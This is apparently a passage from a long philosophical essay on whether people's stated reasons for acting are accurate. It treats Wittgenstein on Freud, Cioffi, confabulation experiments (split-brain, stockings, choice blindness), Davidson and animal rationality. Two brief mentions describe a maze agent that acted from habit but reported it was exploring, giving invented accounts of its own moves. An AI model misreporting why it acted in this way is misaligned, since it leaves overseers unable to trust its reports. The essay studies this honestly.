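Wittgenstein thought Freud's explanation of a patient's laughter was a "muddle" between a cause and a reason. If the analyst has discovered what caused the laughter, the patient's agreement cannot confirm it, just as agreeing with a doctor about the cause of a stomach ache does not show that the doctor is right. But Freud treated agreement as the mark of a successful analysis. Wittgenstein therefore compared the analyst to a critic who points out that the bass is too loud and succeeds if the listener comes to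 hear the music that way. On this view, what the patient accepts can only be his reason for laughing. Wittgenstein granted that the patient had not been conscious of this reason at the time, but he considered "the reason was subconscious" a way of speaking, not the discovery of a new region of the mind.

Freud had some grounds for thinking that he was making discoveries. Syrigos, in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Interpretation of Dreams*, describes experiments by Hippolyte Bernheim that Freud knew about. Bernheim's subjects carried out instructions they had received under hypnosis, could not recall them, and were puzzled by their own behaviour. But Bernheim knew what he had told them to do, so he did not need their agreement to establish the cause. An analyst who traces a laugh to a hidden wish usually has no such independent evidence of the cause.

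In 1946, Wittgenstein told his friend Rush Rhees that Freud's account of dreams tempts people to say "Yes, of course, it must be like that", and called it a "powerful mythology". This complaint differs from the one in the lectures, where the patient's agreement is what makes an interpretation correct. Here, people agree because the story is attractive. *Wittgenstein on Freud's Psychoanalysis* (Franciotti, 2017) discusses Levy's objection that Wittgenstein contradicted himself by both giving the patient the final word and taking it away. Franciotti replies that the patient does have the final word, but only after the analyst has taught him what to say.

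This plausibly describes what can happen in therapy. But if agreement alone made an interpretation correct, it would not matter how the analyst had obtained the agreement. Wittgenstein's worry about mythology makes sense only if some sincere agreement counts for less than other sincere agreement.

According to Franciotti, Freud warned that a patient's simple "yes" might itself be a form of resistance and had to be judged in context. Freud also accepted that the analyst must use suggestion to overcome resistance, and called the treatment a kind of "post-education". In its defence, he argued that patients later do much of the work themselves, recovering memories and correcting the analyst's inferences. Franciotti objects that by then they have learned to interpret themselves as a psychoanalyst would.

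### Cioffi's charge and the defence of psychoanalysis

Partisan Review (1998) reports that Frank Cioffi, a philosopher and persistent critic of Freud, suspected Freudians of exploiting the confusion between reasons and causes to protect their theory. If a patient acknowledges the motive that the analyst proposes, they count this in its favour, because a person's acknowledgement matters in identifying her reasons. But if she rejects the motive, they do not count her rejection against it, because the motive is also a cause and can operate whatever she thinks of it.

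Giving agreement more weight than refusal is not absurd in itself. Suppose an analyst gives a proposed motive a probability of 0.5. Because of resistance, she expects patients to accept a real motive only 20 per cent of the time, but a false one only 5 per cent of the time. Acceptance then raises the probability to 0.8, while refusal lowers it only to about 0.46. But if she persuades patients to accept false motives 15 per cent of the time, acceptance raises it only to about 0.57. And if refusal does not lower the probability at all, acceptance cannot raise it. Cioffi's charge is therefore right about anyone who gives refusal no weight, and for everyone else much depends on how often patients accept false motives.

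In a London Review of Books review of a collection of essays on Freud, Cioffi argued that a person's agreement can settle some explanations but not others. If someone is amused by the phrase "a positively Norekdal style" and says that it reminded him of a character in Ibsen, his account of his amusement is not a hypothesis. Freud was offering a hypothesis when he gave the same account of why the phrase appeared in one of his dreams. A dreamer can't say how his mind put a dream together with the authority that a listener has in saying what he found funny. Cioffi also cited Jean-Paul Sartre, who asked how a patient could compare the analyst's picture with his true state if he had never known that state.

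Donald Davidson's view that reasons are causes offers a reply to Wittgenstein. If a motive can be both a reason and a cause, Freud was not confused when he looked for an action's cause and expected the patient to recognise it. This clears Freud of a conceptual mistake, but it does not show that any particular patient's agreement is good evidence, so it does not answer Cioffi's charge.

Other defenders rely on how well an interpretation fits, not on whether the patient accepts it. Fritz Schmidl used Freud's case of a woman whose husband had been impotent on their wedding night. The husband had kept running from his room to hers, and in the morning he poured red ink on the sheets so that the maid would not notice. Years later, the woman repeatedly ran into a room where the tablecloth was stained, rang for the maid, and made sure the maid could see the stain. Schmidl argued that the resemblance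 justifies linking the ritual to the wedding night without appeal to a general law. Cioffi accepts that fit can be evidence, but he doubts Freud's judgement of it and notes that some of the resemblance may come from Freud's wording.

Leslie (1998), in *Freud after Wittgenstein*, defends a larger role for the patient. A general law about people with similar childhoods would not help a patient see why *he* behaves as he does. The analyst has to persuade him to see his behaviour under a new description, and Leslie argues that the resulting explanation can be true even though it depends on his acceptance. She recognises the danger that this would make whatever the patient says is right count as right, so she looks for further standards within psychoanalysis and the wider practice of explaining behaviour. Such standards would be enough to reject a description that the patient accepts only to please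 his analyst. It is less clear that they would help when two descriptions both meet them and the patient could have come to accept either.

In *Wittgenstein on Freud's 'abominable mess'* (1990), Cioffi says that Adolf Grünbaum concedes too little when he denies that the patient's recognition is relevant, but that those who defend her privileged position claim too much. Suppose a man realises that he has always felt like an unprepared schoolboy, praying for the lesson to end before the teacher calls on him. Cioffi thinks this could answer many questions about the man's life, and that the man's relation to the feeling is quite unlike his relation to an undiagnosed cancer.

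### Three roles for recognition

These disputes combine different ideas about what recognition does. It could make something the agent's reason. It could be evidence of a reason that she had whether or not she recognises it. Or her reason could be whatever she *would* recognise if nothing stood in the way. It helps to compare these views on three cases:

- Ana went left to avoid her former friend, and would have turned round if he had crossed the hall. She sincerely denies that she was avoiding him.
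- Ben resigned because of his low pay, and would have stayed for a better salary. His analyst suggests that he did it to defy his father, and after months of sessions he sincerely agrees, although this is false.
- The minister who passed the tax on sugary drinks to benefit his shares tells reporters that he did it to reduce obesity.

If recognition makes something a reason, then the friend's position was not Ana's reason but some other kind of cause. Anscombe accepted this result for unconscious motives. Ben is a harder case. On this view, his sincere agreement with his analyst means that he resigned to defy his father. But before the analysis he would have said, just as sincerely, that he resigned because of the pay. Either his reason changed long after he had left the job, or something other than his recognition made one of these answers wrong. Queloz could treat Ben's agreement as an exception,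 like self-deception. But the context that reveals the exception would be that more money would have kept him in the job, so this fact seems to determine his reason. The minister's statement does not count, because Wittgenstein requires truthfulness. Even so, it is natural to say that the minister is lying about something he already knows, not that his reason depends on what he would say if he were honest.

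If recognition is only evidence, the cases are easier to judge. Ana's denial counts against the claim that she was avoiding her friend, but what her colleague sees of where she goes when the friend moves may outweigh it. Ben's agreement counts for little if his analyst would have obtained it anyway, and the minister has an obvious motive to mislead us. But then we can no longer use recognition to define what a reason is. Ana might also recognise that she habitually turns left, and her saying so would be evidence of that habit. This view needs another way to distinguish reasons from habits, and it does not support the recognition claim, because a reason could exist without this kind of evidence.

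The remaining view resembles Stich's allowance for blocked access to beliefs. Ana would name her former friend if she could bear to admit that he still upsets her, Ben would name his pay if nobody had influenced him, and the minister would name his shares if he had nothing to lose. This view still ties reasons to what agents would recognise, but it allows them to be sincerely mistaken. It also explains why Ana's stored rule about the order of adjectives is not her reason, since she doesn't recognise it even though nothing seems to be stopping her.

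But Ben's analyst will say that "it was the pay" was the obstructed answer, and that therapy removed the obstruction. To decide who is right, we need to know what would have made Ben stay. Once we know that, we have good evidence of his reason without asking what an unobstructed Ben would say. This view is therefore more useful for limiting which causes can be reasons than for finding out which of them someone acted on.

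### Being wrong about which reason it was

Wittgenstein's account has the same trouble as Anscombe's with a case in which Ana sincerely says that she went to look at the board, when she was really hurrying away from her former friend. A causalist will say that she is right about how the board could be useful to her, so she can only be mistaken about which consideration moved her.

In Wittgenstein's own examples, a person could give a wrong account of what he did. A painter who worked automatically might sincerely say that he copied the sample. Wittgenstein also describes someone who writes 1, 4, 9, 16 beneath 1, 2, 3, 4. The results fit the rule for squaring, but they also fit any number of other rules. Wittgenstein says that the rule for squaring was *involved* only if the person used an expression of it to get the results, for example by writing it down in algebra. Whether the person did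 so is a fact about the past, which he could misremember.

A follower of Wittgenstein could reply that Ana did not consult a sample or write down a formula, so there may have been no process for her to misreport. Even if so, there is still a fact about what she would have done without her friend there, and that fact conflicts with her answer.

The causalist also doesn't have to accept Wittgenstein's claim that causes are found by experiment. Cioffi asks in *Through the Psychoanalytoscope*, in the London Review of Books, what experiment could show that the Count of Monte Cristo hounded his former persecutors out of vengeance rather than idle malice. Nobody can rerun the count's life, but the fact that he chose the men who had wronged him is surely relevant to what his motive was.

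Queloz argues that Wittgenstein could have accepted much of this. He finds that Wittgenstein's arguments count only against the claim that reasons *are* causes, not against the claim that explanations by reasons are causal explanations. On this view, as in Capraru's suggestion to causalists, Ana's believing that her friend is on the right can help to cause her action, while her reason is where he stands. Davidson later denied that beliefs are "little entities lodged in the brain", and Queloz suggests that Davidson may have been closer to Wittgenstein than to the causal theory he inspired.

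This makes reasons and causes compatible but Ana's authority harder to defend. If "she went left because he was on the right" is a causal explanation, then her denial is a claim about what did not cause her action. By Wittgenstein's own standard, such a claim is normally a hypothesis, and other people may have better evidence for it than she does.

Wittgenstein's associate Friedrich Waismann recorded the example of a train driver who stops at a red signal and says he did so because the signal means "stop". The cause may have been a long-established habit or something like a reflex, but according to Waismann, the driver's reason is still the one he gives. Elsewhere, in a remark that Cioffi quotes, Wittgenstein says that whether such an explanation gives a reason or a cause depends on how the signal affected the person. It gives a cause if the signal acted on him like a drug, and a reason if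 he acted as though someone had told him that red means "stop".

The later distinction between normative and motivating reasons favours this second remark. Suppose a driver would brake at a red light even after learning that it no longer meant "stop". He can still cite a rule that justified his braking before the change, and he may sincerely recognise it as his reason. But the rule did not guide him, so he is in much the same position as the maze agent that went to the cue out of habit and said it was exploring.

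## How accurately people state why they acted

If a driver brakes from habit but cites the traffic rule, an observer cannot easily show that the explanation is wrong, because the habit and the rule would both make the driver stop. Psychologists avoid this problem by causing the behaviour themselves, as Bernheim did with hypnosis, and then asking people why they acted. Many of the answers are wrong, though in some recent experiments people were much more accurate than experts had expected.

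### The shovel and the chicken shed

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient they called P.S. Surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to control his epilepsy. After that, each half received visual information only from the opposite side of where he was looking. The left half controlled speech and his right hand, and the right half controlled his left hand.

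Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. P.S. could have said that he did not know why his left hand chose it, but he gave a reason instead. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constructs explanations of the person's behaviour from whatever information reaches it.

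This is a very clear case of confabulation, since the experimenters knew the cause and P.S. seems to have believed his answer. But he was one patient, and his surgeons had cut the main route by which information about the snow could have reached his speech. The case shows that someone can give a fluent explanation without access to the cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

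Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually lack direct access to the causes of their behaviour. They ran two of their tests in shops, under the guise of a consumer survey. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no. In a similar test with four different nightgowns, 378 people also favoured the right-hand end.

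Nisbett and Wilson came across the effect of position by accident while trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look along a row from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of target answers doubled on average, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited one as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

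People also cite causes that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. They rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise, yet 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older work, including an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, he casually set a cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and they all credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

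Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause behaviour of that kind, not by remembering what caused it. Someone who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people enjoy parties, and perhaps checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. His answer may well be right, but only because the general theory happens to fit his case.

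### Whether position was the right thing to ask about

The stockings example is the most famous of these, and it shows less than people often suppose. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection wrongly expect it to reveal the psychological causes of a decision, when its proper object is the process of deciding.

A shopper might handle the last pair of stockings, find that it feels smoother, and choose it for that reason. The pair is no smoother than the others, but if she acted on its apparent smoothness, then that was her motivating reason, just as Othello's was an infidelity that never happened. The pair's position explains why it seemed smoother. She has stated her own reason correctly but left out an explanatory reason that she had no way to notice.

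A different shopper might have pointed to the last pair without thinking about smoothness, and come up with that reason only when the interviewer asked. Her answer would be a confabulation. The experiment cannot distinguish these two shoppers, because both choose the same pair and say the same thing. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each was thinking before being asked why, or whether she would have switched to another pair that really was smoother.

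The same defence works less well for Maier's cord experiment. The people who credited the twirling weight were wrong about how they had reached a solution, which is surely part of the process of deciding.

### The comparison with observers

In the most ambitious experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people know more about their own judgements than a stranger could guess. Students read a long file on a woman who had applied to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The students rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, predicted how such details would affect their own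 judgements.

| Rating | Correlation of students' reports with actual effects | Correlation of students' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The students were very accurate about intelligence and very inaccurate about everything else, and the observers were about as accurate as the students on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same theories, which are accurate for intelligence because our culture has clear standards for what counts as a sign of it. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

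These correlations are much less reliable than they look. Each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.11 across five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The averages could also hide individuals who correctly reported what influenced them. If the spilled coffee made half the readers warm to the applicant and put off the other half equally, its average effect would be zero, and every reader who correctly said that it had influenced her would count as mistaken. Critics who reanalysed the data soon afterwards found clear evidence that the students did have access to their mental processes.

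*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised the wider case. It argued that the review of earlier research was selective, and that demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects, could explain the new data. It also objected that treating similar answers from participants and observers as proof that participants lack access confounds the test. This objection is strong, because participants who can see their own reasons and observers with a good theory will give the same answers, so on Nisbett and Wilson's criterion nobody could ever show awareness of an obvious reason. If a man walks out of a restaurant because the waiter insulted him, any stranger could guess why, but that does not show that the man is guessing too.

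Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged some of the weaknesses. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They allowed that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also allowed that a detail could be necessary for a response without being its most important cause, in which case people who cited something else may often have been right.

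### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

These experiments compare groups, so they can show that position influenced shoppers in general but not that it influenced any particular shopper. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect inaccurate explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

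The researchers analysed 354 of these switches. People noticed only 46 of them (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even including those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. They noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. In the interviews, the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with switched photographs to those who had noticed nothing, and 84 per cent said they would have spotted the switch.

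Most people then explained the choice they had not made. Some of their explanations cannot have been true of the original choice, because they cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a fair-haired woman said that he liked her dark hair. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented a second study as a way to revive the research that Nisbett and Wilson had started. Among its 80 new participants, the detection rate was 27.5 per cent.

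*Choice blindness in financial decision making* notes that many participants miss the switch even when researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social pressure. Researchers have also found the effect with consumer products and with moral and political attitudes, so it is not limited to faces seen for a few seconds.

Johansson and colleagues suggested that people may also make up explanations of their real choices, because nobody could tell those explanations apart from the ones given for switched photographs. But the similarity is weak evidence for this. Someone who looks at a photograph to remind herself what she liked about it will give the same sort of explanation whether or not the photograph has been switched, and if it hasn't, she will usually be right. Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent also produced both true and invented accounts of its moves by a single mechanism.

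It is also unclear what the participants were wrong about. They may have forgotten which face they chose, and then sensibly explained the choice they believed they had made. Or the switch may have changed their minds. A participant who sees the card may come to prefer the woman with dark hair. Her reasons would then be true of her present preference, and her only mistake would be to think she had it all along. Johansson and colleagues mention further work of their own in which switches did alter people's later choices.

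A minority of the explanations fit the face the person had originally chosen but not the one on the card they were holding. One participant, holding the photograph of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015) points out that the usual interpretations barely cover what such people are doing right. They seem to have remembered a reason after losing track of the face it applied to.

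### Guided recall

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people could do better with help. They repeated the face experiment with the 2006 photographs and again made three switches per person. After two of the switches, they asked for reasons in the usual way, and participants noticed about as rarely as before. In the remaining trial, they handed the photograph back face down and conducted an "elicitation interview" before the participant saw it. Participants noticed 80 per cent of these switches.

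The interviewer in this method brings the person back to the moment she made her choice and asks what she was seeing, hearing and feeling, rather than why she chose as she did. If she drifts into generalisations or justifications, he leads her back to that moment. He also watches for signs that she is reliving it, such as slower speech, unfocused eyes and the use of "I".

Petitmengin and colleagues took their result to confirm that people are usually unaware of how they decide, and to show that they can become aware of it through mental acts that require training or guidance. Detection of switches rose from about one in five to four in five, which is impressive. However, a participant could notice that she was holding the wrong photograph without knowing why she had chosen the right one. Having just described the face in detail, she might detect the switch because she remembered the face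 better, even if her description of her reasons were partly invented. The interviews do give good reason to think that the original choice left more of a trace than the earlier studies suggested.

Petitmengin and colleagues also distinguish the criteria for a decision from the mental steps someone takes to make it. A man choosing his clothes may know he picked his shoes for comfort without noticing that he first pictured himself at a meeting and then imagined how his feet would feel after an hour's walk. So a person can be right about their reason while unaware of much of the process.

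### Reported weights and fitted weights

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people know the criteria behind their choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute.

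The researchers compared these statements with the weights that best fitted the choices. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 will value A at 0.675 + 0.04 = 0.715 and B at 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46, and should choose A. Someone who weights both equally should choose B. Researchers can learn a good deal about a person's weights from a hundred such choices, without relying on what she says about them.

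Earlier studies of this kind had assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of participants did. The others took shortcuts, such as looking at one decisive attribute, and a model that ignores these shortcuts will make people's accurate explanations of their choices look inaccurate.

For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many participants had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they had taken. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

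Morris and colleagues also showed observers one participant's choices each and paid them according to how accurately they stated that participant's weights. The observers' correlations averaged roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the participants themselves. The participants therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test for awareness. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, their predictions of the participants' accuracy averaged 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

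The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people generally don't know how they make their decisions, but the conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the table listed the candidate reasons in words. The experiment included nothing comparable to the position of the stockings. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be less accessible when nobody lists them, and they suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues on their choices. Participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personality or ability measures the researchers tried predicted it.

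### When giving reasons changes the preference

Asking people to give reasons for a judgement can change the judgement. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler gave 49 students five strawberry jams to taste, which experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

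Wilson and Schooler thought the students had cited features that came easily to mind and were easy to put into words, such as a chunky texture, and had then adopted the opinion those features seemed to support. On this account, a student's reasons might match her new rating perfectly but give no information about her first reaction to the jam.

The finding doesn't depend on the experts being right, which would be a questionable assumption in matters of taste. Both groups tasted the same jams, and writing down reasons was enough to change how students rated them. In a later study by Wilson and colleagues, students who had listed reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it some weeks later than students who had not. This suggests that listing reasons did not improve students' judgments by their own standards either.

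This is a problem for the view that people understand their preferences only once they can state reasons for them. Someone made to justify her liking for a jam may end up with a clearly stated preference that differs from her original one. Preferences should shift less where words already capture what matters, as in a table of homes to rent, or in Ana's case, where "the board lists the platforms" leaves out very little.

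### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

Peter Carruthers offers a general theory of these errors, most fully in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people have a single mental faculty for working out what anyone thinks, wants and intends. They apply it to others using what those others do and say, and to themselves using what they can perceive of themselves, including their behaviour, circumstances, inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. They can't perceive their own judgements and decisions, so they have to infer them. They do this so quickly that they don't notice, and they think they are observing their own minds directly.

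On this theory, when Ana says that she went left to read the board, she is interpreting her own behaviour. She may have said "where's the board?" under her breath and felt relieved to see it. Her colleague could not have heard or felt these cues, so her explanation will usually be more accurate than his. But if the cues mislead her, she will not be able to tell from her experience. This explains why people sound equally sure of true and false explanations. Carruthers directly disagrees with Wittgenstein here, because his theory makes Ana's statement of her reason a hypothesis.

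The main objection is that confabulation shows only that people sometimes interpret themselves. They might have direct access to many of their decisions and rely on interpretation only when that access fails. Carruthers replies that a theory with two methods is more complicated, and that people should then feel a difference between direct access and interpretation, but they don't appear to.

That reply has some force, though a person could use two methods without sensing which one she was using. Morris and colleagues' results do not settle the matter. Their participants knew their own weights better than the observers did, but Carruthers would expect this because the observers saw only the choices and heard none of the inner speech. A better test would have participants think aloud as they chose, with the observers listening. If the participants still knew their own weights much better, Carruthers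 would need to find some further evidence that only they had.

### Whether rationalisation is useful

Fiery Cushman argues in "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020) that the reasons people invent for their actions serve a purpose. By rationalisation he means working out what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them, although something else caused the action. He thinks this is useful because habits, instincts and social norms contain useful information. A habit reflects what has worked for a person before, and a norm may reflect what has worked for her community, but neither comes in a form that she can reason with.

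A few frightening encounters might lead a woman to always take the long way home from the station, until years later she does it purely out of habit. When a visitor asks why, she says that the short way is dangerous at night. That belief did not cause her to take the long way tonight, but it is probably true, and she can now pass it on to the visitor or use it to decide where to live. On Cushman's view, her explanation has improved her reasoning about future choices even though it is a fiction about why she acted.

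In a commentary on the paper, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman overlooks how common and harmful rationalisation is in the ordinary, pejorative sense, where someone favours a conclusion for bad reasons and then looks for good ones. The minister with shares in low-sugar drinks may come to believe sincerely that he acted for the children, and this belief will make him harder to correct.

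A related difficulty is that rationalising can mislead people, as the laboratory cases show. A shopper who concludes that the right-hand stockings had the finer knit has formed a false belief from a quirk in how people choose from a row. When a switched photograph changes someone's later preferences, she has learned from a choice she never made. Cushman can fairly reply that people are rarely deceived like this in ordinary life. But rationalising an action is useful only if the action had some wisdom in it, and the person usually can't tell whether it did. Even when rationalising is useful, as with the woman from the station, it doesn't accurately explain what she did.

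### Causes that people report well and badly

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify a cause of their behaviour correctly when they noticed it, when it was plausible, and when there were few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger has just hit someone, that person knows why he dislikes the stranger. They also expected people to do well where they had been taught explicit rules. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, can say at least roughly how much weight they give to a test score or an earnings ratio. Morris and colleagues add that people can report how much weight they personally give to different attributes, even when observers do not guess those weights, at least when the attributes are in plain view and people know that they should be paying attention.

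People are bad at identifying causes that seem irrelevant or too minor to matter, such as the order of items in a row, a recently learned word or the number of bystanders at an emergency. Nisbett and Wilson predicted similar trouble with tone of voice and posture, for which we have few words, and with things that didn't happen, such as someone not smiling. The insomniacs in an earlier study of Nisbett's blamed stress and overlooked the overheated bedroom. Delay should make all of these errors worse, because people forget the actual influences and substitute typical ones. People also credit plausible causes that had no effect, such as the noise of the power saw.

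Most of the causes that people miss would not have been their reasons anyway. Nobody thinks that lying on the right of a table counts in favour of a pair of stockings, so a shopper who fails to mention it has not overlooked a consideration she acted on. Such omissions do not threaten the recognition claim, which requires only that an agent be able to recognise her *reasons*. False positives, in which people accept reasons they did not act on, are a more serious problem, but for the idea that accepting something as a reason makes it one. They are real counterparts of Ben's mistaken agreement with his analyst.

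The experiment with switched faces comes closest to testing the recognition claim directly. Suppose a participant chose one woman's face for her smile but, a few seconds later, explains the choice by citing another woman's dark hair. The stated reason is not the real one, but the claim requires only that the participant could recognise the smile as the reason. The guided interviews suggest that many such people could if asked the right questions. The results are a bigger problem for the self-understanding claim, which requires participants to state the reason themselves. In the standard experiment, most could not tell that they were explaining the wrong choice.

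## Acting for reasons that one cannot state

Johansson and colleagues could ask people why they had chosen a face, but a dog scratching at the door cannot answer such a question. Donald Davidson thought that a creature without language has no beliefs, and his theory of action implies that such a creature never acts for a reason.

### Davidson's argument from belief to language

Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, but nothing about the dog's barking would tell us whether it believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, whereas we could find out whether a person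 believed this. Davidson added that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow.

He did not think these points were decisive. His main argument, which he had begun to develop in "Thought and Talk" (1975), can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent acts for a reason only if it has beliefs.
2. An agent has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
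3. An agent has the concept of a belief only if it communicates with others in a language.
4. Therefore, an agent without language never acts for a reason.

The first premise comes from Davidson's theory of action, in which a primary reason includes a belief. He supports the second with an example about surprise. You believe there is a coin in your pocket, empty the pocket and find none. To be surprised, and not merely startled, you have to notice that your belief was false, which means having a thought about that belief. Davidson held that a creature that could never notice a difference between what it believed and what was true would have no beliefs.

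The third premise is that two speakers get the idea of the contrast when they respond to the same object, say different things about it, and so learn that there is something either of them could be wrong about. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that this was the only way to get the idea, but he could not think of another.

Hans-Johann Glock rejects the second premise. A believer must be able to make mistakes and correct them, but it need not think of them as mistaken beliefs. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and tries under the next bush has corrected a mistake about where the bone is, and we can explain this without supposing that it thought about its own mind. In "Can Animals Act for Reasons?" (2009), Glock also argues that reasons are facts, not states of mind. The dog's reason for barking could then be the fact that the cat is up the tree, provided that the dog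 can respond to that fact.

Susan Hurley argues against the assumption behind the remark about trees, that a reason must belong to a wide network of thoughts. In "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003), she discusses a chimpanzee called Sheba, who had to point to one of two dishes of sweets. The dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and she got the other one. She kept pointing to the fuller dish and so kept getting fewer sweets. When the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals, which she had learned to read, she began pointing to the smaller number straight away. She needed no retraining, so this was not a drilled habit. Hurley thinks that Sheba acted for a reason with the numerals even though she could not apply it to the sweets. If so, Stich's inferential integration is too strong a requirement for a reason, because Sheba's grasp of which choice got her more sweets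 was confined to one setting.

José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), accepts something close to Davidson's third premise. He argues that one can examine a thought only by putting it into a sentence, which one can then hold in mind and inspect. But he denies that believing something requires examining the belief. The content of an animal's belief can be determined by the conditions in which acting on it would get the animal what it wants. On his view, a gazelle can act on the belief that lions are absent from a waterhole, but it cannot ask whether its evidence for that belief is good.

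This seems the strongest objection, because it keeps Davidson's plausible claim that thinking about beliefs is a sophisticated achievement and rejects only his claim that every believer must be able to do it. It could also be proved wrong, since an animal that could assess its own evidence would be a counterexample.

### Chimpanzees and undercut evidence

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, propose a test for the ability to think about one's evidence. Suppose you believe that your phone is on the dining table, and then you see that the table is empty. What you see overrides your belief because it supports the opposite, and you can respond to it without assessing your evidence. Other discoveries undermine a belief by showing that the evidence for it is unreliable. If a porter tells Ana that her train leaves from platform 4, and she then notices that he was reading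 yesterday's timetable, she has lost her reason to believe him but has gained no reason to think that platform 4 is wrong. Melis and Monsó argue that responding to this kind of discovery requires thinking about one's evidence.

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about where a reward was (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, *Science*, 2025). In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue favouring one box and chose, then got a clue favouring the other box and chose again (procedure reprinted by the animal advocacy group Projeto GAP in *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking*, 2025). In the first experiment, the weaker clue was a rattle from inside a box and the stronger was a view inside through a glass pane. In the second, the weaker clue was traces of food behind a box and the stronger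 was a rattle. Some trials ended after the first choice, which counted, so the chimpanzees could not treat it as a rehearsal.

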